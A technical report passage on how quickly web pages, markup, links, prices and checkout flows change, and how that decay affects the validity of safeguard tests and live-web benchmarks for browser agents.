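The newest measurement, in *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), counted organizations that run trackers, the third-party services that record visits. A week after the first visit, a crawl found 0.95 times as many of these organizations on the same internal pages. In a separate comparison on 450 sites, the ratio was 1.01 after three months. These counts don't measure changes in text, and one tracker may have replaced another, but they show that pages can keep a similar number of tracking organizations while their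 advertisements change. Access was less stable. Over three months, the share of landing pages that refused the crawler rose by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval, 1.8 to 5.8). In a safeguard test, such refusals would stop previously working cases from running.

The best broad figures are still those from 2002 and 2003 for page changes over a full year, and those from 2007 for hourly changes to pages that people visit. Figures that count any difference in the file are probably much too low for today's web. The 11.5% for simultaneous requests is probably also too low, because sites have added so much advertising and personalization. Rates of text change are likely to be somewhat low, although the newer evidence comes from only two topics and from news. There is no good reason to expect the figures for the lasting frame of a page to be too high or too low, since better publishing tools make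 redesigns easier but also let a site replace its offers every hour without changing anything else.

### What a changed page tells a tester

Suppose a tester monitors the pages behind 100 test cases and reruns a case whenever its page changes. With the half-life of 20 months from the earlier example, about one case becomes invalid in a week. If the pages behave like GDELT's news articles, an alarm for any change in the HTML will go off for about 95 of them. The invalid case is probably among the 95, but the alarm is practically useless for finding it, because each flagged case has about a 1.05% chance of being the invalid one, compared with 1% for a case picked at random.

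An alarm for changes in the main text would flag about 20 pages. If the invalid case is among them, each alarm has a 5% chance of being right, which is a real improvement. But the invalid case may not be among them, because the alarm misses changes to the markup, and software that extracts the "main text" of a shop page may well discard the buttons.

Announcements from websites aren't much better. Many sites publish a sitemap, a file that lists their pages and can give the date each page last changed. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) checked such signals for pages in the Bing data set in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*. Fewer than one in five signals came with an actual change, and the signals missed more than half of the changes. The researchers, most of them at Google, point out that "change" has no agreed definition. A site may report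 a corrected typo that a search engine ignores, but fail to report a new header.

An unchanged page is stronger evidence that a safeguard still works than a changed page is that it has failed, but it isn't proof. The HTML can stay the same while a script it loads from another address starts to draw a different payment form. A shop may also have added a "Buy now" button to a product page that the tester doesn't monitor.

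A tester could make a more useful alarm by following Bing's templates and extracting only what the safeguard depends on, such as the label of the final button, the number of steps before it and the address of the card form. The alarm should also go off if the template stops finding the button, because a rule tied to the same element may have stopped working. However, to read the final button, a program has to put a T-shirt in the cart, fill in an address and go to the payment step, which is most of the work of running the test case.

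## How long markup, links and addresses last

A program that reads a payment button's label must first find the button in the page's markup, and so must a safeguard rule that forbids the agent to click it. If either one finds the button by its path in the markup, one extra container element can make it fail.

### Element paths over five weeks

Adar's team measured how long elements stayed at their original paths on 37,160 pages. The table's last column gives the half-life implied by the loss since the previous row.

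| Time since the first download | Elements still at their path (mean) | Half-life in this period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97.4% | 26 days |
| 1 week | 91.7% | 69 days |
| 5 weeks | 84.3% | 231 days |

A tester who stopped after the first week would calculate λ = −ln(0.917) ≈ 0.087 per week and expect

e^(−5 × 0.087) ≈ 0.65

after five weeks. So the prediction would be 65%, when in fact 84.3% of the elements were still in place.

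The losses were uneven across pages. The median page kept 99.8% of its elements, so at least half the pages lost almost nothing. The mean was only 84.3%, so the other half must have lost about 31% on average.

A model with two groups of elements nearly reproduces the table. If 16% of elements had a half-life of about a week and the rest never moved, 91.7% would remain after one week and 84.3% after five, matching the measurements. After one day 98.4% would remain, slightly more than the measured 97.4%, so some elements must disappear faster than this model assumes. The stable 84% will eventually move too, but five weeks of data can't show when.

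The team left out elements that disappeared within the first hour, many of which were probably advertisements. The table therefore overstates how long an element picked at random from a page is likely to last. A tester can apply the same filter by reloading the page an hour later, before relying on a path. A second check after a week is also useful, because the elements that remain by then have an average half-life of about 33 weeks, compared with eight weeks at the start.

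### How long extraction rules last

Longer records come from people who collect data such as prices or film credits from websites. They use **extraction rules**, also called wrappers. Each rule uses the markup to find the same kind of fact on many pages. A simple rule might take the second cell of the table in the second block. An extra block above the table would break that rule, just as an extra container can break a safeguard rule.

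This problem was already familiar in the 1990s. In *Regression Testing for Wrapper Maintenance*, Kushmerick (1999) wrote that the formatting behind such rules "often" changes, and used 27 real sites to test a program that detects broken rules. In *Wrapper Maintenance*, Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2011) followed 27 rules on 23 sources, including Amazon and Yahoo's stock quotes, from May 1999 to March 2000. In 438 comparisons they found 37 changes, of which 30 came from the sites and seven from edits to the rules themselves.

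If the team followed all 27 rules for the full ten months, 30 changes correspond to a half-life of about six months. But they stored results every 7 to 10 days, which should have produced at least 800 comparisons in that time. There were only 438, so they probably followed many of the rules for less time. Calculating from the 438 comparisons gives a half-life of 10 to 14 weeks. The true figure is probably between these two estimates.

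Extraction rules at Yahoo failed faster. *Optimal Schemes for Robust Web Extraction* (Parameswaran, Dalvi and colleagues, 2011) reports, from experience with a large extraction system, that ordinary rules lasted two months on average and that about one in 50 broke every day. At that rate, half would be broken after 34 days. The paper doesn't describe the sites involved, so it is hard to tell how typical this is.

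To make extraction rules last longer, Dalvi, Bohannon and Sha used old copies of pages to model how sites insert, delete and relabel elements, and then used the model to write better rules (*Robust Web Extraction, A Principled Approach*, talk, 2010). They tested these rules on director names in the film database IMDB. *Robust and Noise Resistant Wrapper Induction* (Furche, Guo and colleagues, 2016) reports that 86% of the rules created from one copy of a page still worked on the next copy, two months later. That is a half-life of about nine months.

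Furche and colleagues repeated the test with their own method for three periods and got 100%, 86% and 86%. Each period had 15 copies of the pages, and therefore 14 steps from one copy to the next, so 86% presumably means that two steps failed. One more failure would have lowered that result to 79%.

In their main experiment, which was much larger, they followed more than 100 popular pages from over 50 sites through the Internet Archive from 2008 to 2013, in steps of 20 days. Fifty rules that each selected a list of items, such as news headlines, lasted 815 days on average, with a median of 568 days. Of 53 rules for single items, such as a search field, six broke within 100 days, 27 lasted between 100 and 400 days, and 20 lasted longer.

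| Source | Rules | Measured result | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameswaran and colleagues | Ordinary rules at Yahoo | 1 in 50 broke each day | About 5 weeks |
| Lerman and colleagues | 27 rules, 1999 to 2000 | 30 changes caused by sites | 10 weeks to 6 months |
| Dalvi, Bohannon and Sha | IMDB director names | 86% survived two months | About 9 months |
| Furche and colleagues | 50 rules for lists, 2008 to 2013 | Median of 568 days | About 19 months |

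The longest half-life is about 16 times the shortest. Some of the gap must come from the choice of sites, but how people or programs write the rules also matters a great deal. Furche and colleagues compared their program with another on the same type of TripAdvisor hotel page between 2012 and 2016, so both sets of rules went through the same redesigns. Their program's ten highest-ranked rules lasted 67% of the period on average, while the other program's rules lasted 32%.

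Rules that find an element by its full path from the top of the page are the most fragile. In the 2008 to 2013 experiment, the full path to the target changed 4.1 times on average while one of the researchers' own rules kept working. For the list rules, it changed about once every 200 days. On the two sites that the researchers checked by hand, the most common change was a shift in position, such as the fourth block becoming the third. Their rules survived these shifts because they relied on a few landmarks, such as an element's ID or a fixed label beside it.

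The class names and IDs that rules use to find parts of a page can change too. One site renamed a class (a label that developers attach to elements, mainly for styling) from "hp-content-block" to "homepage-content-block", and another shortened an ID from "searchInputArea" to "searchArea". Visitors may have seen no difference, but any rule that relied on the old name stopped working.

### Why rules fail, and how to notice

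For a safeguard, the reason for a failure matters as much as the date. Furche and colleagues found that in 24 of the 51 cases where their single-item rules stopped working, the site had removed the item. In seven others the item was still there, but the program's rule and one written by an expert failed at the same time, usually during a redesign of the whole site. Faulty copies in the archive ended another seven tests early.

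A well-written rule for a payment button might last longer than the median of 568 days suggests, because a shop can drop a news box from its home page but always needs a way to take payment. However, none of these studies tracked a payment button, so it would be unwise for a tester to count on this.

Lerman and colleagues point out that after a redesign, a broken rule sometimes extracts the wrong data instead of producing an error. Their program learned patterns from correct results, for example that a street address usually starts with a number followed by a capitalized word. If new results no longer fitted the pattern, the program raised an alarm. It caught 35 of the 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms, one of them because a reference site had changed "km2" to "sq km".

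A tester could check a payment button in the same way, by confirming that the element at the expected place is still a button and that its label still resembles "Place order". In the earlier example, where one test case in 100 became invalid in a week, about 23% of this check's alarms would be correct if it had the same error rates as the program by Lerman's team. The alarm for any change in the HTML was correct about 1% of the time.

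Language models can now write new extraction rules when old ones break, so repair takes less work, but the new rules aren't always good. In *LiveWeb-IE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two models write rules for ten websites, first from copies made in the early 2010s and then from the same pages in November 2025. They kept only pages where the fact to be extracted was unchanged. They scored the rules by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) with recall (the share of correct values that the rules extract).

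For methods that read the HTML, F1 fell by about 15 points with GPT-4o and 17 points with Qwen-2.5-72B. It fell by only 8 to 9 points for the team's own method, which first finds the right region in a screenshot. These drops suggest that the markup of these pages has become harder to work with. They don't measure how long a rule lasts, because the models wrote new rules for each version. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

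Precision stayed above 92% in every case, while recall fell by 9 to 22 points. So the newer rules failed mostly by missing values and seldom extracted wrong ones. Someone collecting prices will notice the missing values, but when a safeguard rule finds no payment button, the agent carries on unless its developer has told it to stop when the rule finds nothing.

Weninger, Palacios and colleagues (2015) found in *Web Content Extraction* that the performance of general-purpose extractors also tends to decline as web design changes. These extractors look for features such as dense text and don't depend on one site's markup, and developers once thought them immune to redesigns.

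### Pages, links and addresses

A test case also depends on the route through the site, from the first address to the last step. In their year of weekly crawls, Ntoulas and colleagues found that in an average week about 8% of pages had an address not seen in any earlier crawl, and about 25% of links were new. After a year, 24% of the original links were left.

That is a large loss, but much smaller than the weekly figure suggests. If a random quarter of the links had disappeared every week, fewer than one in a million would have lasted the year. Sites must have kept replacing some links, such as those to the latest news, and left others alone. Many of the lasting links were probably in menus, which an agent needs more often than links to old news.

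Pages disappeared more slowly than links. New pages replaced half of the original ones in about nine months, and slightly more than 40% of the originals were still available at the end of the study. The researchers tried to fit a straight line, an exponential curve and an inverse polynomial to the losses, but none fitted well.

The crawler found about 70% of the original pages in the second week but 75% in the fourth, so some of the "missing" pages had only been temporarily unreachable. It had missed them even though it tried each page up to three times during a crawl. A tester should therefore retry a failed case on another day before discarding it.

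Some of the new pages were old pages at new addresses. Ntoulas and colleagues identified a page by its address, so a move counted as one page lost and one page gained. Each week 8% of the pages were new, but only about 5% of the text was new when they compared it in passages of 50 words. They concluded that at most 62% of the content on new pages was really new. A move breaks a test case that starts from a stored address if the site doesn't redirect visitors, but it may not affect a case in which the agent starts at the home page and searches.

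The same researchers estimated that only 20% of all web pages would still be accessible after a year. They multiplied the share of pages that remained on their sites (40%) by the share of sites that a separate survey found still online a year later (roughly 50%). The survey identified sites by IP address, so it could count a site that moved to another server as lost, which probably makes the 20% estimate too low.

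Pew Research Center (2024) found that 54% of Wikipedia pages have at least one reference link to a page that no longer exists. The share of individual addresses lost is lower. If every Wikipedia page had 20 reference links, a loss of 3.8% of the addresses would be enough to give 54%.

Pew Research Center also tracked a sample of tweets from spring 2023. After three months, nearly one in five was no longer publicly visible. In 60% of these cases the account had become private or disappeared, and in the rest the account holder had deleted the tweet. A test case that asks an agent to reply to a particular post could therefore stop working even if the site's design stays the same.

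An address that still works may lead to different content. Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) found in *Scholarly Context Adrift* that three out of four web references in scholarly papers lead to content that has changed. Checking for error messages would miss these changes.

Lost addresses usually cause less trouble for a safeguard test than broken rules, because the test case fails visibly. Safeguards that rely on a list of addresses are the exception. If a bank moves its login page to a new domain, the old entry no longer matches, and the agent can open the new page without asking.

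### One template, many test cases

The calculations so far treat each element, rule or page separately. But a site generates many of its pages from the same template, and one edit to the template changes all of them. Parameswaran and colleagues describe sites with thousands or millions of similarly structured pages. If the T-shirt shop puts a new container around its "Add to cart" button, the path to the button changes for every product at once.

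Gibson, Punera and Tomkins (2005), in *The Volume and Evolution of Web Page Templates*, found that templates made up 40 to 50% of all web content and that this share was growing by 6 to 8% a year. They took a random sample of sites from a crawl of two billion pages and examined about 200 pages from each. They counted an element as part of a template if it appeared in identical form on at least 10% of the site's pages.

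On catalogue sites, most of which sell products, 59% of the HTML was in templates. Even this figure may be too low for a tester's purposes. A block with the same layout but a different product name on each page doesn't count as identical, although a single edit can change its layout everywhere.

Most pages on a site shared a basic layout, including a header and footer. But only three of about 3,000 distinct template fragments appeared on more than one site, and two of those were notices that a page had moved or that an error had occurred.

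How often templates change is less certain. Using the Internet Archive, Gibson and colleagues found that the text of a template typically lasted between 50 and 300 days, and perhaps 5% lasted two years or more. Even a new menu entry counted as a change of template, so most of these changes were probably much smaller than a redesign. The study also left out the most durable templates, because it could only measure those that had both appeared and disappeared between the first and last copies of a page.

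Dontcheva, Drucker and colleagues (2007), in *Changes in Webpage Structure over Time*, come closer to measuring redesigns. They studied about 12,000 pages on 20 sites for five months. The structure of sites with few visitors hardly changed. Busy sites made mostly minor changes, but some of these sites changed drastically about once every couple of months.

This is hard to reconcile with rules that last 568 days on popular pages, unless many rules survive even drastic changes or the busiest of the 20 sites were unusual. The second explanation is quite possible with so few sites. For a large shop, a tester could reasonably plan for a major structural change every few months to every two years, and should replace this guess with an estimate from the shop's own history in the Internet Archive.

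Shared templates make the result of a safeguard test much less predictable. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of a redesign within three months, and a redesign makes all the test cases on that site invalid. A tester with 100 cases can spread them over 100 sites or put ten on each of ten sites:

| After three months | 100 sites, one case each | 10 sites, ten cases each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of invalid cases | 10 | 10 |
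| Chance that no case is invalid | 0.003% | 35% |
| Chance that 20 or more are invalid | 0.2% | 26% |

With ten sites, the average is the same, but the tester has a good chance of seeing no change and almost as good a chance of losing a fifth or more of the test.

In reality a redesign might spare some of the cases. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if cases on the same site fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With n cases in total and m on each site, the test gives about as much information as

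n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 100 cases on ten sites and ρ = 0.5, this is about 18. If a tester then finds 10% of the cases invalid, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 31%. With 100 independent cases, it was 5.5% to 17.4%.

Spreading the cases over more sites helps only if the sites don't share software. In 2005 sites shared almost no template text, but many shops now use a checkout run by a company such as Shopify. Ten shops with the same provider may have different-looking product pages and still change their payment step on the same day. For cases that end in a purchase, the tester should therefore group shops by checkout provider as well as by domain when calculating m.

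## Differences between kinds of website

Average rates of change are a poor guide to how fast a particular site changes. People use browser agents to shop, book flights, move money and fill in official forms, and these sites change for different reasons. Researchers have measured some kinds of site closely but haven't measured others at all.

### Topic, domain and depth

Adar's team broke down the results of their 2007 crawl by topic, top-level domain (the last part of a site's address, such as .com) and how deep a page lies within its site.

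| Pages | Mean time between changes |
|---|---|
| News | 33 hours |
| Sport | 66 hours |
| Industry and trade | 218 hours |
| .com | 126 hours |
| .edu (mostly US universities) | 161 hours |
| .gov (US government) | 169 hours |
| Home pages | 80 hours |
| Five or more levels deep | 199 hours |

Topic made the largest difference and domain the smallest, which isn't surprising because .com covers newspapers, shops and banks. Checkout pages usually lie several levels deep, but they may not change as slowly as the deep pages in a crawl. Those are mostly things like old articles and product pages, which have little in common with a payment form.

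Pages that are rarely updated tend to change more with each update, possibly because companies save up corrections for the next relaunch. A low change rate is therefore slightly less reassuring than it looks, since one relaunch can invalidate more test cases than a dozen small edits.

In Adar's results, the .com and .gov domains differ by only about a third, but earlier crawls found a much wider gap. Fetterly and colleagues report that half of the .com pages Cho and Garcia-Molina followed had changed after 11 days, while it took four months for half of the .gov pages to change.

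The crawl by Fetterly's team suggests an explanation. They too found that pages changed more often in .com than in .gov or .edu. But when they excluded pairs of identical versions, the remaining changes were about the same size in most domains. So domains probably differ mainly in how many of their pages stay unchanged for months. Cho and Garcia-Molina included those pages, whereas Adar's averages cover only pages that changed at least once in five weeks.

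Breakdowns like these can also be badly misleading. Fetterly's team at first found that 27% of German pages changed largely or completely every week, compared with 3% of all pages. About 60% of the excess disappeared when they removed the spam servers. They also found that pages of 32 KB or more changed much more often than pages of 4 KB or less. Pages have grown since 2002, so these thresholds are out of date, though the pattern may still hold.

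The evidence is mixed on whether popular websites change more. More popular sites had more structural change in the small study by Dontcheva's team, but popularity made almost no difference in the Korean crawl.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) uses repeated crawls of German university websites and finds that about 27% of page addresses turn over each year, a half-life of 2.2 years. Nearly 60% of pages on the popular sites that Ntoulas's team crawled had disappeared after one year.

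The method is useful for any tester who compares two crawls. Each crawl of the university sites reached only about 46% of the pages, so a later crawl misses many pages that still exist. After t years, the share of the first crawl's pages that turn up again is roughly

0.46 × 0.73^t

After one year, the overlap between crawls is 34%, which looks like a loss of 66% although the real loss is 27%. With several crawls at different intervals, a tester can plot the logarithm of the overlap against time. The slope gives the true loss, and the value at time zero gives the crawler's coverage.

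### Shops

Prices are the best-measured part of an online shop because statistical offices and central banks need them to calculate inflation. Gautier and Prades (2025), in *Monitoring food price changes in the euro area in real time*, analysed 62.7 million prices from ten online supermarkets in Germany, France, Italy and Spain between April 2022 and December 2024. In an average week 9.8% of prices changed, or 6.0% excluding changes that reversed within three weeks. Counting all changes, the weekly share ranged from 7.9% in Germany to 13.1% in Spain, though the difference may come from the particular supermarkets rather than the countries.

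Inflation also affected the rate. Excluding temporary changes, 8.6% of prices changed each week up to March 2023, while food prices were rising fast, and 5.5% changed each week after that. A rate measured in one year can therefore be wrong for the next, even if the shop works as before.

For other goods, the German statistical office collected the prices of 2,680 products in 14 online shops every hour from December 2016 to March 2017 (Blaudow and Burg, 2017, *Dynamic pricing as a challenge for Consumer Price Statistics*). Most were clothing, household goods and electronics.

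| Price changes in three months | Share of products |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 22.1% |
| 4 to 15 | 23.1% |
| More than 15 | 11.7% |

The shops differed widely in how often they changed prices. In one, 84% of the products kept the same price for the whole period, while in another only 5% did. In a third, nearly half the products changed price more than 15 times. Blaudow and Burg found no clear pattern by type of product, so a tester would learn more from a week of prices at the shop being tested than from an average for clothing.

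Most price changes don't affect whether an agent asks before it places an order. They matter when the test case or the safeguard contains an amount. In the euro-area data, the average change was about 15%. If the T-shirt with the $30 limit costs $27 on the day of the test, a rise of that size takes it to $31.05, and the agent should no longer buy it. A $20 shirt would stay under the limit after the same rise. Testers can avoid most of this problem by leaving a wide margin between the price and the limit, except in cases meant to test the limit itself.

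Products also disappear. The German study started with 3,050 products in 15 shops, and about 12% were missing from the final analysis. One shop had closed. The 12% includes technical failures and omits products that disappeared late in the study, so it is only a rough measure of how many disappeared. Some shops had reused an old article number for a new product or redirected customers to a similar one. This is more worrying for a safeguard, because an agent that opens a stored address could order the wrong item without getting an error.

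Much less is known about how often layouts change. *Design of Automatically Adaptable Web Wrappers* (2011) remarks that sites such as eBay and Facebook undergo "countless, although often invisible, structural modifications", but gives no rate. The German statisticians stored one set of element paths per shop and left time between collections to repair them, which shows they expected the paths to break. The best available figure for major structural changes at a large shop is still the rough estimate of once every few months to once every two years. No published study appears to count how often shops add or remove a checkout step, or change their terms of sale.

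### Travel booking

Airfares change often, but the average interval between price changes is misleading. The Los Angeles Times' *When is the best time to buy plane tickets?* (2017) cites an annual study which found that airlines typically list a flight for 11 months and change its price every 4½ days. That makes about 74 changes per flight. *CheapAir.com's Annual Airfare Study Reveals the Best Times to Buy Domestic Flights* (2022) analyzed 917 million US fares and counted 53 changes, down from 69 the year before. CheapAir sells tickets, but it has little obvious reason to get this number wrong.

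The changes are probably more frequent close to departure. *Price Discrimination in International Airline Markets* (2021) found little movement in most fares until about 100 days before departure. By the day of departure, the middle half of flights cost between 75% and 185% of their first observed fare. As a hypothetical example, if 43 of CheapAir's 53 changes came in the last 100 days, the fare would change every 2.3 days in that period and about every 24 days before it.

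A test case for a flight on a fixed date therefore becomes less stable as the date approaches, and then stops working. If the tester writes "a flight five months from today" instead, each run happens at the same, fairly quiet stage of ticket sales.

Hotel prices can change within the hour. *PriceAggregator* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the booking site Agoda stores prices from outside suppliers and shows customers the stored copies, because it can't ask the supplier at every search. According to the paper, most online travel agents keep such copies for only 15 to 30 minutes. In its example, Agoda rechecked the price of one room in Amsterdam after 31 minutes and again after another 32, and the price had changed both times. The example doesn't show how typical this is. Agoda found that how long a price lasts depends mainly on the check-in date and on whether the hotel is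 sold out.

The stored copies create a problem for confirmation safeguards. Agoda checks the price with the hotel only after the customer has clicked to book. An agent may therefore ask its user to approve €150, click, and learn that the room now costs €165. The agent ought to ask again, but a test will cover this case only if the price happens to have changed in the previous few minutes, so two runs on the same afternoon could test different things.

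The pages also change constantly. *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) reports that Booking.com ran more than a thousand experiments at once and tested every change this way, from bug fixes to entire redesigns. If ten experiments affected a booking page and each independently showed a change to half the visitors, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the page. Two visitors would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing the same version.

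The booking steps need not have changed a thousand times, because many experiments concern small details or infrastructure, and a company drops designs that perform badly. Furche's team tested extraction rules on a TripAdvisor hotel page, which gives some idea of how long markup lasts. Very roughly, their own program's rules lasted three years and the other program's lasted one. But the page only gave information about a hotel and had no payment form.

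### Banks, public services and private accounts

No one appears to have published how often banks change their transfer forms or account settings pages. Safeguards that rely on a list of addresses are affected when a bank moves to a new domain. Established banks presumably do this rarely, because customers have learned to distrust unfamiliar addresses, but when two banks merge, one of their addresses may be dropped.

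The .gov figures above describe public information pages, but the forms where an agent could do damage, such as a tax return or a benefit claim, usually require a login. These forms probably change on known dates, such as the start of a new tax year. A constant λ would describe this pattern badly, because a test case might stay valid for eleven months and then fail overnight. The tester should run it soon after the new form appears, whatever the average rate of change.

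On social media, posts are the fastest-changing part that anyone has measured. The losses in Pew Research Center's sample of tweets imply a half-life of roughly ten months. A tester can avoid this loss by creating test accounts and writing the posts. The tester cannot control the layout and menus, and the only evidence of how often they change is the remark from 2011 about countless changes.

Mail and business software are similar. The tester decides which messages exist in a test mailbox, so its content hardly changes. The program around it can change, such as where the "Send" button sits, whether the provider offers a few seconds to undo, or whether a reply goes to everyone by default. OpenAI has tested GPT-6 Astra on this kind of software, but there seem to be no published figures on how fast it changes.

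Business software can change even when the vendor does nothing, because the customer can often reconfigure it. For example, an administrator may remove an approval step from the purchasing form. A company that tests an agent on its own systems can ask the administrator to report such changes, but testers cannot ask this of a public online shop.

### Behind the login

In these examples, most actions with serious consequences happen on pages that ordinary crawlers never reach. Whether testers can use public pages instead depends on what they want to know.

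The closest comparison is a security study, *To Auth or Not To Auth?*, for which Rautenstrauch, Mitkov and colleagues crawled 200 popular sites in July 2023, once logged in and once with a fresh browser. Security headers, the instructions a server sends to make the browser block certain attacks, were nearly the same in both crawls. The team suspects most sites set these headers centrally for all their pages.

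The scripts differed more between logged-in and public pages. Logged-in pages loaded code from an average of 23.7 outside parties per site, compared with 19.9 for public pages. The logged-out crawl missed 178 of the 1,231 outside parties found in total. On 66 of the sites, scripts also added other scripts over 20% more often after login, so an alarm that monitors only the HTML file would probably miss more changes on logged-in pages. Some sites also gave logged-in users a portal with buttons and hardly any links, where a crawler that follows links soon gets stuck.

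*Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) compared the number of endpoints, the addresses on a site that answer a browser's requests, found on 61 sites with and without logging in. On 79% of the sites, the logged-in crawl found no more endpoints than the public one. This supports the paper's use of a public crawl to survey security settings. It is weaker evidence about payment forms, because a logged-in crawl could find the same number of endpoints but different ones.

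Rautenstrauch's team could not register on 170 sites because these required a payment, a phone number or something similar. Sites where an agent can spend real money are likely to be overrepresented among them, since a bank, for example, will rarely open an account for a research project's invented customer. Neither study measured change over time. Both compared public and private pages at one moment, and two pages that look quite different can still change on the same day.

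Public pages are probably a fair proxy for changes to the whole site. If a shop replaces its header, menu and button style, its account pages will usually change too, although some shops rebuild them later. A public crawl provides no evidence about changes made only to the payment step.

There are good reasons to expect payment steps to change less often than product pages:

- Regulation fixes part of the sequence. The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires two independent proofs of identity for many online payments, so a shop can't drop this step just to make buying easier.
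- Many shops leave payment to an outside provider, and a provider with thousands of customers has to be careful about changing a form that all of them depend on.
- A mistake costs sales immediately, so a team with a working checkout may prefer to leave it alone.

But the checkout is also where a small improvement earns the most money, so it is an obvious place to experiment. Even if a shared provider seldom changes its payment form, the shop can still change the order of the steps before payment.

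The identity check can also hide a failed safeguard. If the bank asks the user to approve a payment on their phone, the user may stop an unwanted purchase even though the agent never asked for confirmation. A tester who records only whether the payment went through would wrongly conclude that the agent's safeguard worked.

On balance, a tester should assume that the payment form changes about as often as the shop's main template until there is evidence that it changes less. To gather that evidence, someone could log in once a month, go as far as the payment step and write down the steps and labels. A checkout with a constant change rate of λ per month has a probability of e^(−12λ) of showing no change in twelve months. This is still 5% at λ = 0.25, so a half-life of just under three months remains possible after a year without a change. Twenty checkouts from unrelated providers, all unchanged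 for a year, would rule out half-lives shorter than about four and a half years at the same 5% threshold.

### Rates by kind of site

The table combines these figures with earlier ones. "Content" means prices, text and posts, while "structure" means markup, addresses and steps. Entries marked "inferred" are based on reasoning, not measurement.

| Kind of site | Content rate | Structural rate | Quality of evidence |
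|---|---|---|---|
| News | A change every 33 hours (2007); 19.5% of articles edited within a week (2018) | No separate figure | Good for text |
| Shops | 9.8% of supermarket prices a week (2022–24); 57% of other products within three months (2016–17) | Major change every few months to two years (inferred) | Good for prices, weak for layout, none for checkout |
| Travel booking | About 50 to 75 changes per airfare; some hotel prices within the hour | Rules for one hotel page lasted roughly one to three years (2012–16) | Fair for fares, weak for layout, none for booking steps |
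| Banks | Not measured | Slower than shops (inferred) | None |
| Government services | Half of .gov pages within four months (1999) | Changes on legal dates (inferred) | Old, and only for public pages |
| Universities | A change every 161 hours on .edu (2007) | 27% of addresses a year | Good for addresses |
| Social media | Nearly one in five tweets gone after three months (2023) | Frequent, but no rate (2011) | Fair for posts, weak for layout |
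| Mail and business software | Close to zero in a test account (inferred) | Not measured | None |

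## How fast live-web agent task sets go out of date

The rates so far describe single parts of a website, such as a price, an address or the path to a button. A test case needs many of these parts to work at once. The best evidence on how long a test case keeps working comes from live-web task sets, which are benchmarks whose tasks an agent performs on real public websites. They measure an agent's skill and not its safeguards, but researchers who reuse an old set first have to check which tasks still work. Each check gives the number of tasks, the time elapsed and how many tasks no longer work, which is enough to calculate a half-life if tasks fail at a constant rate.

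### Mind2Web and its successors

Mind2Web has the best-documented history. Its makers released it in 2023 with 2,350 everyday tasks, such as finding a particular games console in a shop's catalogue, and stored copies of the pages. About a year later, Pan, Kong and colleagues tried 780 of the tasks on the live websites for *WebCanvas* (2024) and found that 96, or 12%, no longer applied because a site had changed its content or the way it worked. This gives a decay rate of λ = −ln(684/780) ≈ 0.131 per year and a half-life of about 5.3 years.

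By early 2025, a much larger share of tasks seemed to be out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference steps, meaning that the route a person had recorded no longer matched the site. Mind2Web had been released about 1.8 years earlier, which suggests a half-life of roughly two years.

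At the rate from 2024, only 21% of the tasks should have expired by then. Part of the gap comes from dates, because Pan's team excluded every task that mentioned a specific date or time, while Xue's team drew from the whole set. But most of it probably comes from the reference steps, because a redesign can make them useless even when the task can still be done.

A smaller follow-up by Pan and colleagues shows how common this is. They kept 542 of their 780 tasks as a new set, Mind2Web-Live, and monitored it for three months. Seven tasks expired, and the recorded steps changed in another eleven. If changed steps were equally common, relative to expiry, in the original set, the combined rate there would be 0.131 × 18/7 ≈ 0.34 per year. The expected loss after 1.8 years would then be

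1 − e^(−0.34 × 1.8) ≈ 0.46

This almost matches the 47% that Xue's team found. The ratio is based on only 18 tasks, so such close agreement is partly luck. But the two checks are compatible, and there is no need to assume that websites began to change faster after 2024.

The estimated half-life of Mind2Web-Live depends on how many tasks the team monitored. Pan and colleagues use the name for all 542 tasks, but Xue and colleagues describe the set as having only around 100, about the size of its 104-task test split. Losing 18 tasks in three months gives a half-life of about five years if the base is 542, and eleven months if it is 104. The original set's expiry rate of 12% a year doesn't show which base is right, because it lies between the 5% implied by a base of 542 and the 24% implied by a base of 104. The larger base is more likely because it matches how Pan and colleagues use the name.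 Even then, 18 losses are so few that the half-life could be from about three to nine years.

Xue's team built its own set, with 300 tasks on 136 websites, and keeps an update log on the dataset's page, *Online-Mind2Web*. The team updated six tasks in April 2025, the month of the release. On 3 November it updated 36 more that were no longer valid or sat behind a captcha. It updated another ten between 23 November and 2 January 2026, and as of March the log listed no later updates. The 3 November updates imply that the tasks have a half-life of 3.2 years, and the ten later updates imply 3.4 years. At that rate about five more tasks should have failed every month, so the lack of entries after 2 January probably means that nobody was updating the set.

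Three of the six tasks updated in April needed another update in November. If the November failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, this would happen only about one time in 40. Some tasks evidently break more often than others, either because their websites change more or because the first repair was poor. Testers should therefore check repaired tasks more closely than the rest.

### WebVoyager and the "impossible" tasks

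WebVoyager, published in January 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 websites. For tests in 2026, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, kept 536 of them. They started with a list from the project page of *Fara-7B*, Microsoft's small browser-agent model, that already left out 48 tasks as impossible. They then removed 43 tasks on Cambridge Dictionary, which blocked their browser, and 16 whose wording was out of date. Losing 107 tasks in about 2.7 years implies a half-life of ten years.

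That half-life estimate is almost certainly too long. The file with Microsoft's list dates from August 2025, so a task that became impossible in the following year may still count as possible. Pham-Dinh's team also moved the dates in 64 hotel and flight tasks forward by three years. If these tasks count as lost too, the half-life falls to about six years.

The small number of websites adds uncertainty. With 43 tasks per site and a correlation of 0.5 between tasks on the same site, 643 tasks provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. The half-life, estimated at ten years, could be anywhere from 4.5 to 25 years.

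Developers don't even agree on which WebVoyager tasks have expired. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, compared how different teams had used the set:

| Agent | Tasks removed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 0 | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% |
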